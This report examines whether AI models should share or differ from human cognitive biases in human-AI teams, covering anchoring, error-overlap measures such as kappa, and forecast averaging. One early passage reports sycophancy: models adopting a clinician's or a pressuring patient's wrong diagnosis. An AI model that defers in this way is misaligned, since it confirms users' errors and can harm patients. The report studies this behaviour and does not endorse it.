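# Should language models match or diverge from human biases and memory in human-AI teams?

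## What it means for a model to think like its human partner

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same task, usually with the person making the final decision. For example, a doctor might check a diagnosis with a language model, or an analyst might ask one for a second forecast. Both partners make mistakes, and some human mistakes come from cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgement from a stated standard of logic, probability or accuracy. The model's developers can build it so that its errors, reasoning or memory resemble those of people (matching) or differ from them (diverging).

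A doctor might see co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which protect people with weak immune systems against infection, on a patient's drug list, infer HIV, and settle on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies it. But the same two drugs are routine after chemotherapy, and this patient has a lymphoma that has come back. An assistant that interprets the list as the doctor did will confirm the wrong diagnosis, while one that interprets it differently may ask about chemotherapy. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the doctor's mistake in a real evaluation, fixing on Kaposi sarcoma throughout the first round of a lymphoma case. The evaluators classified the error as anchoring, the name psychologists use for the same habit in people.

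An assistant can also pick up the mistake from the doctor. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some clinicians saw the model's diagnoses first. Others wrote down their own and pasted them in with the case, and the model had instructions to disregard them. The researchers then sampled 58 cases, half from each group. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had. This agreement doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong, since the clinician was often right, and both groups outscored clinicians working without AI. The sample is also small and GPT-4 is old, but newer models still give way. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), when a patient with a wrong belief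 pressured the models, they switched their leading diagnosis to that belief 23.2% of the time.

A doctor and a model can reach the same wrong diagnosis because they reason alike or because the model defers to the doctor, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Asking the model for its diagnosis before it sees the doctor's opinion prevents deference, but it doesn't prevent errors that both would make independently, such as misreading the same drug list.

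### Four meanings of "human-like"

In the loosest sense, a model thinks like its human partner if it is equally accurate. But if a doctor and a model each get 80 cases out of 100 right, they may miss the same 20 cases or 20 entirely different ones. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, therefore scores a model's agreement with the usual human answer separately from its agreement with the correct one, and finds that the two scores diverge.

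A model may match human accuracy when it receives all the information at once but not when the information arrives gradually. Earlier studies gave language models completed emergency-department records and found them close to physicians at judging how urgent a case was. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, instead gave six models a nurse's conversation with a patient piece by piece. They scored agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and larger errors are penalized more. On completed records, the best model scored 0.701. On 50 simulated conversations in which the models and three emergency clinicians could choose when to give a final answer, the best model scored 0.295 and every clinician scored above 0.88. Most models answered early, while the clinicians tended to wait. Deleting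 the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the models' answers, but deleting later turns hardly affected them. The models were anchoring on the main complaint, which the clinicians mostly did not do. A bias described in psychology textbooks may be absent in the particular person a model works with, which is a reason to compare the model with that person rather than with people in general.

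Making the same errors is a stricter test. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They took a program that solves each puzzle, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept only the edited programs that exactly reproduced a wrong answer from a person or a model. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers they considered, both human and machine. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs that reproduced human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5.2% in a control that measured how much the editing itself shortens programs. Both people and models had used rules that were too simple.

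That still does not establish the reasoning process. In the study, two different programs reproduced a typical human error. For one wrong grid, one program used a fixed colour where the correct rule looks for the rarest colour, and another also changed how the rule selects objects. LeGris and colleagues state that a recovered program does not by itself explain how anyone arrived at the rule.

Researchers disagree about whether models reach their answers the way people do. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar verdicts, but their justifications drew on patterns of wording, while people appealed to facts, past events and experience. He concludes that the models' reasons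 bear no resemblance to human ones. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues nearly the opposite for everyday reasoning. Changing a single word in a problem raised or lowered accuracy in people and models alike, which the paper takes as a sign that they share mechanisms and that people may be matching patterns too. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. A written justification may not record what produced the verdict, and the same word change can affect two different mechanisms. The word-change experiment is probably the better guide for a designer, because it at least predicts where both partners will fail.

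The last meaning concerns internal representations, the way a system encodes what it perceives. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. One way to measure it is to ask people how similar pairs of images are, then check whether the model's internal activations are close together for the pairs people rate as similar. Object-recognition models that perform better often match human similarity judgements less closely. Closer alignment also does not reliably make a model behave more like a person.

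### Having a bias and predicting one

*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) defines anchoring as the tendency to rely too heavily on a reference point, even an irrelevant one, when making an estimate. Suppose a buyer sees an asking price of £1,000 for a used machine worth about £400. If the buyer's estimates usually move 30% of the way towards the first number the buyer sees, the buyer will say £580. An assistant with the same bias will also say £580, and the agreement will look like confirmation. An assistant that models the bias without sharing it will predict the buyer's £580 but give £400 as its own answer. It can also use the prediction to reduce the bias, for instance by offering its estimate before the buyer sees the asking price.

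An assistant can predict human errors accurately without being prone to them. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) proposes a similar kind of AI partner, one with an explicit model of its user's goals and beliefs, and of their limited time, memory and attention. The paper treats many biased judgements as a reasonable use of those limited resources. A system that models these limits can predict the resulting mistakes and help correct them.

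Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, builds models that learn to predict one person's choices. She tells Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, that such a model starts near chance and, in some controlled tasks, reaches up to 95% agreement with the person after a few dozen decisions. This figure measures prediction and does not show whether advice based on such a model would avoid the errors it predicts.

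An assistant could share some of its user's biases and still fail to predict them. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reviews earlier findings that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, introduces cognitive biases, and that language models expect people to behave more rationally than they actually do.

### Partner or stand-in

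Some models take a person's place instead of working beside one. User simulators play the part of human users so that developers can train or test another system, and social scientists use models to stand in for survey respondents. A model does this job badly if it avoids the mistakes people make, whereas a model that works as a partner may be useful mainly because it avoids them.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary assistant training moves a model away from writing as people do and towards writing what they like to read. Developers commonly collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one. But people may prefer an answer they would not write themselves. Let p(y) be the probability that a person writes answer y, and r(y) a score for how much people like it. If a model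 already writes as people do, preference training shifts it towards a new distribution q(y), proportional to p(y)·exp(λ·r(y)), where λ sets how strongly preferences count.

Suppose 70% of people write a curt answer and 30% a thorough one, and readers score the thorough answer 1 and the curt one 0. With λ at 1, the model's target is to write thorough answers 54% of the time. This helps users but makes the model inaccurate as a simulator of them. Setting λ to −1 reverses the preference and lowers the share to 14%, which is too low to match people. Yuan and colleagues prove that, unless people like all the answers equally, the distance from human behaviour is zero only at λ = 0 and grows as λ moves away from 0 in either direction.

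They then trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on answers that people had written online. The more heavily they weighted the answers by preference, the less probability the models gave to unseen human answers. Training directly on human answers with equal weights restored more human-likeness than telling the model to adopt a persona. Developers therefore cannot assume that a popular assistant will also simulate users realistically. However, the models are small, and the experiments concern how people write answers, not how they reason, so a preference-trained assistant may well keep many human biases.

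### Human memory and model memory

Memory raises the same choice, but the choice is harder because human and machine memory have different parts. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment, often estimated at around four items. People can hold more by chunking, or combining several details into one familiar unit. For example, an experienced doctor can hold fever, stiff neck and sensitivity to light as a single pattern that suggests possible meningitis, while a student holds them as three separate facts. Over longer periods, people tend to remember the gist of what they heard and lose the wording. They also forget both useful and outdated details, especially those they never return to.

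A language model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and that ordinary use doesn't change. The context window is the text the model can attend to at once when it answers, such as the conversation so far and any supplied documents. Many assistants add an external store, a database or set of files from which software copies passages into the context window. The model may still not use those passages, since *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* notes that models sometimes disregard a supplied document and answer from their weights.

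A context window is only loosely comparable to working memory, because it can hold whole documents word for word and nothing in it fades after a few seconds. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that a model's internal components do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory. Having information in the window also doesn't ensure that a model uses it well. In the triage experiment by Srirag and colleagues, models could pull relevant facts out of the later conversation. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the probability given to the correct urgency level fell as the conversation went on, on average to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value.

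A memory strategy determines what to store, compress, retrieve and forget. Matching would mean giving a model memory like a person's, which has tight limits, keeps the gist and forgets. Diverging could mean building an assistant that stores the exact dose its user has forgotten.

### The main positions

Collins et al. and Gonzalez come closest to the view that human-like partners are easier to work with. Collins et al. ask for "thought partners" that understand us, that we can understand, and that share with us an accurate picture of the world. To design them, they draw on how people model one another. Gonzalez's "cognitive AI" starts from models of how people learn and decide. Both want machines to reason more like people without copying human mistakes. Collins et al. want partners that make up for our limitations, and according to Bittel, Gonzalez's systems should not simply imitate people.

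In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) argue for models whose errors differ from those of their human partners. They consider a decision maker who does not know exactly how good the model is, as is usual with a new system. If the model's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, the decision maker can still use its answers in a way that guarantees an improvement. The guarantee is much harder to get if both tend to err in the same direction, which is what they found when they compared people's predictions with those of language models.

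In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose switching between two models, one that agrees with people where they are confident and one that corrects them where they are unsure. They argue that if an AI keeps contradicting people on judgements they are confident about, they will stop listening to it, even when its advice would help.

Byun and Wilder ask how much a person could gain from a model's answer by using it well, while Amin and colleagues ask whether the person will use it at all. Suppose the lymphoma patient's doctor is sure of Kaposi sarcoma. On Amin and colleagues' assumptions, the doctor will keep that diagnosis whatever the assistant answers, so agreeing does no harm and preserves trust for a case where the doctor has doubts. But if a question about chemotherapy could still have changed the doctor's mind, agreeing deprives the patient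 of a chance at the right diagnosis.

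## Measuring how far a model's reasoning errors overlap with people's

A designer can test whether a model would catch its human partner's mistakes or repeat them by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers. The questions need known right answers and should resemble the team's real work. The person and the model answer separately, so neither can defer to the other. The designer then counts the questions both got wrong, compares that count with the number expected by chance, and checks whether they chose the same wrong answers.

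### A worked example

Suppose a person and a model each answer the same 100 questions. The person misses 30 and the model misses 20, including 12 that the person also misses.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the errors were unrelated, the model would miss about 6 (20%) of the 30 questions the person missed. It actually misses 12, twice as many. Researchers have two common ways to put this excess on a standard scale.

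The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of right and wrong answers. Multiply the two counts where person and model had the same result, subtract the product of the two counts where their results differed, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

φ = (62 × 12 − 18 × 8) / √(70 × 30 × 80 × 20) = 600 / 1,833 ≈ 0.33

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a general measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong. The person and the model had the same result on 62 + 12 = 74 questions. Chance alone would give 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, or 62 questions. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

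κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

Both measures are 0 when the errors are unrelated and negative when the partners tend to miss different questions. Their values are usually close because both rescale the same quantity, which here is the gap between a joint error rate of 12% and the 6% expected by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive reading of kappa. Suppose the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the questions and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals that fraction. If their accuracies differ, the formula needs a correction, which gives a fraction of about 29% in this example.

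Oracle accuracy is the score the team would reach if it always chose the right answer whenever either partner had it. Here it is 88%, because the team would miss only the 12 questions that both partners got wrong. With 6 shared misses it would be 94%, even if neither partner became more accurate.

Agreement when both err is the share of jointly missed questions on which the person and model chose the same wrong answer. Phi and kappa don't take account of which wrong answer each gave. If each question has four options and the two chose the same wrong one on 9 of their 12 shared misses, their agreement is 75%, compared with an expected 33% if both had picked among the wrong options at random. The person would see the model agree with them on those 9 questions, and only on the other 3 would its disagreement give them a reason to look again. For numerical answers such as forecasts, researchers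 instead correlate the size and direction of the person's and model's errors.

### How much overlap is a lot?

The model missed only 20 questions, so this pair's kappa could have been at most 0.74, even if the person had missed all 20 too. The observed kappa of 0.32 is therefore closer to its maximum than it looks on a scale that runs to 1. Klein and colleagues show that a difference in accuracy always limits kappa in this way. They recommend using questions that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the copying fraction regardless of the model's accuracy.

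Small samples also make kappa unreliable. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions. For the 100 questions above, a standard approximation puts kappa between roughly 0.1 and 0.5. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to published comparisons of people and vision models, the gap between humans and machines remained, but many of the differences between models did not. A designer who wants to choose the less human-like of two models will therefore need several hundred questions, unless the difference between the models is large.

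The natural baseline for a model's overlap with people is how much people overlap with each other. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, ten people classified the same images, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, with an average of 0.489. A model that scored 0.45 with one of these people would be about as similar to that person as another participant typically was. People are also inconsistent with themselves. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* gave 70 people everyday reasoning questions and later repeated the ones they had missed. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, so many errors recurred, but others were one-time slips that a model could share only by chance.

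### Similar mistakes on different questions

Early evidence suggested that models' reasoning errors overlap considerably with people's. In a syllogism problem, the task is to say what follows from two premises. When told that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This is wrong, because an artist could be a chemist who doesn't bake. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which people give only 3% of the time.

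*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared 139 people's answers to all 64 types of syllogism with those of Google's PaLM 2 models. People were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The syllogisms that the models often got wrong were a subset of those that people often got wrong, and included the three that most reliably misled people. When the premises link A to B and then B to C, people prefer conclusions that run from A to C, even where the order makes no logical difference, and the models showed this bias more strongly.

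One large difference was on the 37 of the 64 syllogism types where the right answer is that nothing follows. People are reluctant to give that answer, but the models almost never gave it, and their accuracy on these types was close to zero. Eisape and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 2 models, which matched people's overall accuracy but failed some syllogisms that people find easy. All of these models are now several generations old.

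Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers as students. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option questions that students had answered, in subjects from biology to the humanities. When the smallest model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time. Larger models reached 59%, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong answers.

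How human-like that is depends on how often students who get a question wrong choose the most common wrong answer. In an illustration from Liu and colleagues, 30% of students choose B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, all of them wrong, so a student who misses the question has a 46% chance of having chosen B. If real questions look like this, the models, when they erred, chose the most common wrong answer at least as often as a typical student who erred. But the probabilities that the larger models gave to the wrong options tracked students' choices less well, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.37. These fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the researchers scored the text of each option separately instead of its letter.

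Studies that compare which questions newer models and people miss find much less overlap. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests people and AI agents (models that search and act over several steps) on 500 questions about collections of documents. People missed 86 questions, and the agents' overall accuracy was similar. Yet agreement between people and each agent, measured by kappa, was only 0.06 to 0.24, while some models from different families reached 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. On 107 questions, only the people or only the agent failed. When only the people failed, they had usually misunderstood something (64% of cases). When only the agent failed, it had missed the right document in 43% of cases and misread it in another 43%.

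LeGris and colleagues found the same split on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The most common human error was to tie the rule to the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape out red, but in the first two examples that shape is also the rightmost, so some people coloured the rightmost shape. Such errors made up 45% of the human errors the researchers could model. The figure was 43% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B when it reasoned briefly, and 62% when it reasoned at length.

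The more accurate models also made mistakes that were harder to tell from human ones. The researchers trained classifiers to identify whether an error came from a person or a model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the two model settings that were less accurate than people, and 0.57 to 0.63 for the two that were more accurate. But people and models differed in which puzzles they got wrong. Success rates per puzzle correlated at 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models.

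For a team, whether the model and the person get the same questions wrong matters more than whether they make the same kinds of error. Two partners who both oversimplify can still correct each other if they oversimplify different problems.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports closer overlap on everyday questions. If a bowl of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove, the soup will get colder, but people and models often answer that it gets warmer. Of the 46 models tested, gemma-4-12b most closely matched the pattern of the 142 people. It is a small model and was 61% accurate, compared with 71% for people. Its scores on different kinds of question correlated with people's at 0.89. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate, at 87% and 90%, and matched people less well.

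### Models share errors with each other

A second model is less useful for catching a model's mistakes if it makes the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using existing multiple-choice results. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picking. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different architectures.

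Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, the second model will often confirm the first one's error. Kim and colleagues show that when developers use one model to mark another's answers, the marker counts a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A designer who cannot afford human volunteers should not substitute a second model to measure overlap with people.

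### Which human biases models have

Error overlap on a general test doesn't show which biases cause it. To study a single bias, researchers usually write two versions of a question that should get the same answer and differ only in the detail that misleads people.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 such problems to 12 models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, 100 times each. Six concerned preferences. In one, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. In a separate scenario, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. The two choices are identical, because either way the safe option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first case and gamble in the second. The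 other ten concerned beliefs, such as probability estimates, which can be judged against the laws of probability.

On the six preference problems, the larger and newer models answered more like people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer on five of them. On the ten belief problems, the larger and newer models answered less like people and were more often right. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly right on all ten, and its predecessor on two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were mostly right on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five.

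The human answer to a preference problem is a bias only by the standard of expected utility theory, which requires a person to value final outcomes consistently. Someone who cares more about losses than gains might want an adviser who respects that preference. The same reason does not justify an adviser that shares the person's errors about probability.

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten biases, using pairs of short medical cases and prompts that told the models to answer as various clinicians. The figures here come from *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025). GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when the case gave survival rates and 12% of the time when it gave the equivalent death rates. That gap is 63 percentage points, compared with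 34 among physicians in earlier research. GPT-4 also listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible cause every time a case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the same case opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

GPT-4 showed almost no base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test detects 9 of them but gives a false alarm for 89 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, yet people often assume a positive result makes illness likely. GPT-4 calculated such probabilities correctly more than 90% of the time. Gemini's pattern differed from both GPT-4's and the doctors', with no framing effect on the surgery case and some other biases in the opposite direction to human ones.

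Results conflict even for one model and one bias. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi that found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. The wording of the problem may explain the difference, since *CogBias* notes that stating the numbers as counts of people, as in the example above, reduces the error in both people and models.

### Why a bias can be stronger in a model, or missing

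Models learn from human writing, and developers then train them on human ratings of their answers. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* lists both as ways for human biases to enter models. Bini and colleagues conjecture that the ratings make larger models more human-like on preferences, while more data and computing power help them get the right answer when it can be calculated. This fits GPT-4's results on surgery and on base rates. But ratings can't fully explain human-like errors, because the models that Eisape and colleagues tested made such errors even though they had been trained only to predict text.

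Some human errors come from limits that models do not share in the same form. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people missed 86 document questions, 24 of which were each solved by at least 70% of the models. The paper attributes such failures to attention fatigue and overlooked negatives such as "not".

The way researchers count answers can also make a bias look stronger in a model. In a group of doctors, some will favour surgery and others oppose it however the case is worded, so new wording changes only some of their answers. The 500 simulated clinicians were all GPT-4 answering under different descriptions, which Wang and Redelmeier found made little difference. If the wording sways the model, nearly all 500 answers change together. The 63-point gap may therefore reflect GPT-4's uniformity as much as the strength of its bias. This uniformity is also a problem for a doctor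 working with the model, because asking again is unlikely to produce a different view.

### What changes with newer models

Newer models do better on problems that a calculation or a rule of logic can settle. People often judge that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made this kind of error in 18.8% of judgements and people did in 58.5%.

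Anchoring has been more persistent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* describes two studies that found less of it in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a third that still found it in stronger GPT models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measures anchoring in ten models with access to search. On a scale where 0 means no effect, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.5, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.0 and Claude Fable 5 scored 9.6. The older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.5, so stronger models were not reliably less prone to anchoring. In a condition labelled "passive", nine of the ten models scored close to zero, which suggests that the setting matters at least as much as the choice of model.

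Other biases may have reversed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released since 2025 on six biases. All seven anchored as people do, but on four of the other five biases every model leaned the opposite way from people. The evidence is strongest for framing, where a reversal would mean that describing surgery by its survival rate makes the model less likely to favor it. The study used only five items per bias, so the size of these effects is uncertain. If the reversal is real, a designer who checks a model only for human biases will miss the reversed ones. A reversed bias still distorts the model's judgment, but it makes the model less likely to repeat its human partner's mistake.

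### Telling a model to be less biased

The easiest way to make a model diverge from human errors would be to ask it to. Wang and Redelmeier tried this in a follow-up, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025), adding a sentence that told a GPT model to keep cognitive biases and other reasoning pitfalls in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and none of the ten biases disappeared. An answer that discusses bias at length may well reassure a doctor more than it should.

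Bini and colleagues got similar results with a sentence asking models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. Rational answers rose by 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs. Asking the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered rational answers on preferences by 3.9% and had no clear effect on beliefs. Instructions therefore also did little to make the models more human-like.

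Longer instructions did no better. On three of the preference problems, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which did not reduce bias. They then tried a summary of the classic research on how people misjudge risk, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. They suggest that too much information hinders the models. But the four-step procedure was also long and did not have this effect, so the description of human behaviour may itself have made the models' answers more human-like.

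These experiments used older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* finds that asking a model for several estimates does not reduce bias in every case. Any prompt meant to reduce a bias needs testing on the biases that matter for the task, including those it might make worse.

### Where the measurements mislead

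As models improve, they make too few errors to compare. Suppose a person misses 30 questions out of 100 and the model misses only 2. If the person also missed those 2, kappa would be only 0.09, even though every model error was shared. If the person got both right, kappa would be −0.04. A low kappa for a strong model may therefore be poor evidence of how it fails. It is better to report the raw counts and find harder questions, although harder questions may no longer resemble the team's work. LeGris and colleagues faced this problem on ARC, where only 56 of the 400 puzzles they used had errors from both people and every model setting.

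Flaws in the answer key also matter more when errors are rare. Some of the "wrong" ARC answers came from rules that fitted every example the solver had seen and differed from the official rule only on the test grid. Such answers made up 1.7% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could model, and 6.7% of the errors from Qwen3.5-27B, their most accurate model.

A model may also have seen the test during training. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* used medical cases that were already public, and concedes that GPT-4 might have learned from them. It argues that GPT-4 would have scored 100% if it had learned the answers, but a model can remember only some of them. The risk is greater for the classic bias problems, which textbooks have reprinted for decades along with the typical human mistake and the correct solution. A model will look less biased than it is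 if it recalls the solution, and more like people if it recalls the mistake. Researchers can avoid this by writing new problems with the same structure.

A model and a person can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and labels taken from psychology can hide the difference. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates anchoring with an epilepsy patient who collapses and whose heart tracing shows complete heart block. A model that answers "seizure" counts as having anchored on the epilepsy, but it might instead have misread the tracing.

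Researchers can look inside a model for evidence that it shares a reasoning mechanism with people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* identifies some artificial neurons that respond to the particular things in a problem, such as soup or a stove, and others that respond to its abstract structure. Disturbing the first group reduced the model's resemblance to people more than disturbing the second. This supports a shared mechanism but doesn't establish one, because nobody can run the same experiment on people.

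A designer can more simply change one detail of the case and see whose answer changes. Suppose the doctor and the assistant both misdiagnose the lymphoma patient with Kaposi sarcoma. If removing the drug list changes the doctor's answer but not the assistant's, they made the same mistake for different reasons, and the assistant may correctly diagnose the next patient with a misleading drug list.

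## When different errors can improve a team's decisions

Once a designer knows how far a model's errors overlap with a person's, they can estimate whether, and by how much, the differences improve the team's decisions. This is easiest when the person and the model answer separately and a fixed rule, such as averaging, combines their answers. Teams are less predictable when the person sees the model's answer before deciding. This report covers those teams later, using experiments with real users.

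### Why averaging cancels only some errors

Averaging two forecasts offsets errors in opposite directions but keeps any error they share. Suppose a shop will sell 100 units next month, and an analyst forecasts 110 while a model forecasts 94. Their average, 102, is closer to actual sales than either forecast. If the model had forecast 108, the average would be 109, barely better than the analyst's forecast and worse than the model's.

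Over many forecasts, the usual measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared misses. Call it V₁ for the analyst and V₂ for the second forecaster. Let C be the error covariance, the average product of their two errors, which is positive when they tend to miss in the same direction. The mean squared error of the simple average is then:

(V₁ + V₂ + 2C) / 4

If an analyst and a partner each have an error of 1 and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates has an error of 0.5. If their errors are identical, the average still has an error of 1. The table shows what an analyst with an error of 1 would gain from three possible partners.

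| Second forecaster | Own error | Error covariance | Simple average | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, similar errors | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Less accurate, unrelated errors | 1.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Much less accurate, unrelated errors | 4.0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The less accurate partner in the second row is far more useful than the equally accurate one in the first. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) draws the same conclusion from research on forecasting. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in groups made up only of models. Many leading models made highly correlated forecasts, so the best groups combined models that were accurate and different from one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'.

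A simple average with the partner in the third row is less accurate than the analyst alone. Giving the partner a weight of one fifth still improves on the analyst's own estimate, but the analyst needs to know how accurate the partner is to choose that weight.

The calculation also assumes that the errors stay unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people's predictions became less diverse, and sometimes less accurate as a group, when they saw each other's predictions. It warns that something similar could happen when many forecasters privately consult the same model.

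### When a mixed pair beats two people or two models

A hospital that wants a second opinion could ask another doctor instead of a model, so a human-model pair should also be compared with a pair of people. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* works out when the human-model pair is better than both two people and two models, which is a stricter test than beating each partner alone (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022).

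In their model, each partner gives every possible answer a score. The right answer's score is higher on average by an amount a, measured in units of the random noise in the scores. The noise in two partners' scores has a correlation ρ, which is high if they tend to favour the same wrong answers. The accuracy of a pair then depends on a single number, r, and the pair with the largest r is the most accurate:

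- Two people: r² = 2a_H² / (1 + ρ_HH)
- Two models: r² = 2a_M² / (1 + ρ_MM)
- One of each: r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2a_H·a_M·ρ_HM) / (1 − ρ_HM²)

If people and models are equally accurate, a person paired with a model outperforms both two people and two models whenever the mixed pair's members are less correlated with each other than the members of either other pair. If people and models differ in accuracy, the gap in correlation must be larger for the mixed pair to do better.

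Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 145 people and five image-recognition networks, which sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairs of one person and one network were often the most accurate, but only when the difference in accuracy between the two fell within what the researchers call a relatively narrow band. Pairing a person with AlexNet, an older and weaker network, was not always more accurate than pairing two people.

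The band is narrow. Suppose a person answers a two-option question correctly 76% of the time, and the correlations are those the researchers used to predict the band (0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two models). If the model is also right 76% of the time, the formulas give an accuracy of about 78% for two people, 78% for two models and 81% for the mixed pair. The mixed pair remains the best as long as the model's accuracy is between about 71% and 84%. If the person's and the model's errors were unrelated, that range would widen to between 63% and 96%. Making a model's errors less human-like therefore lets it help people who are much better or much worse at the task than it is.

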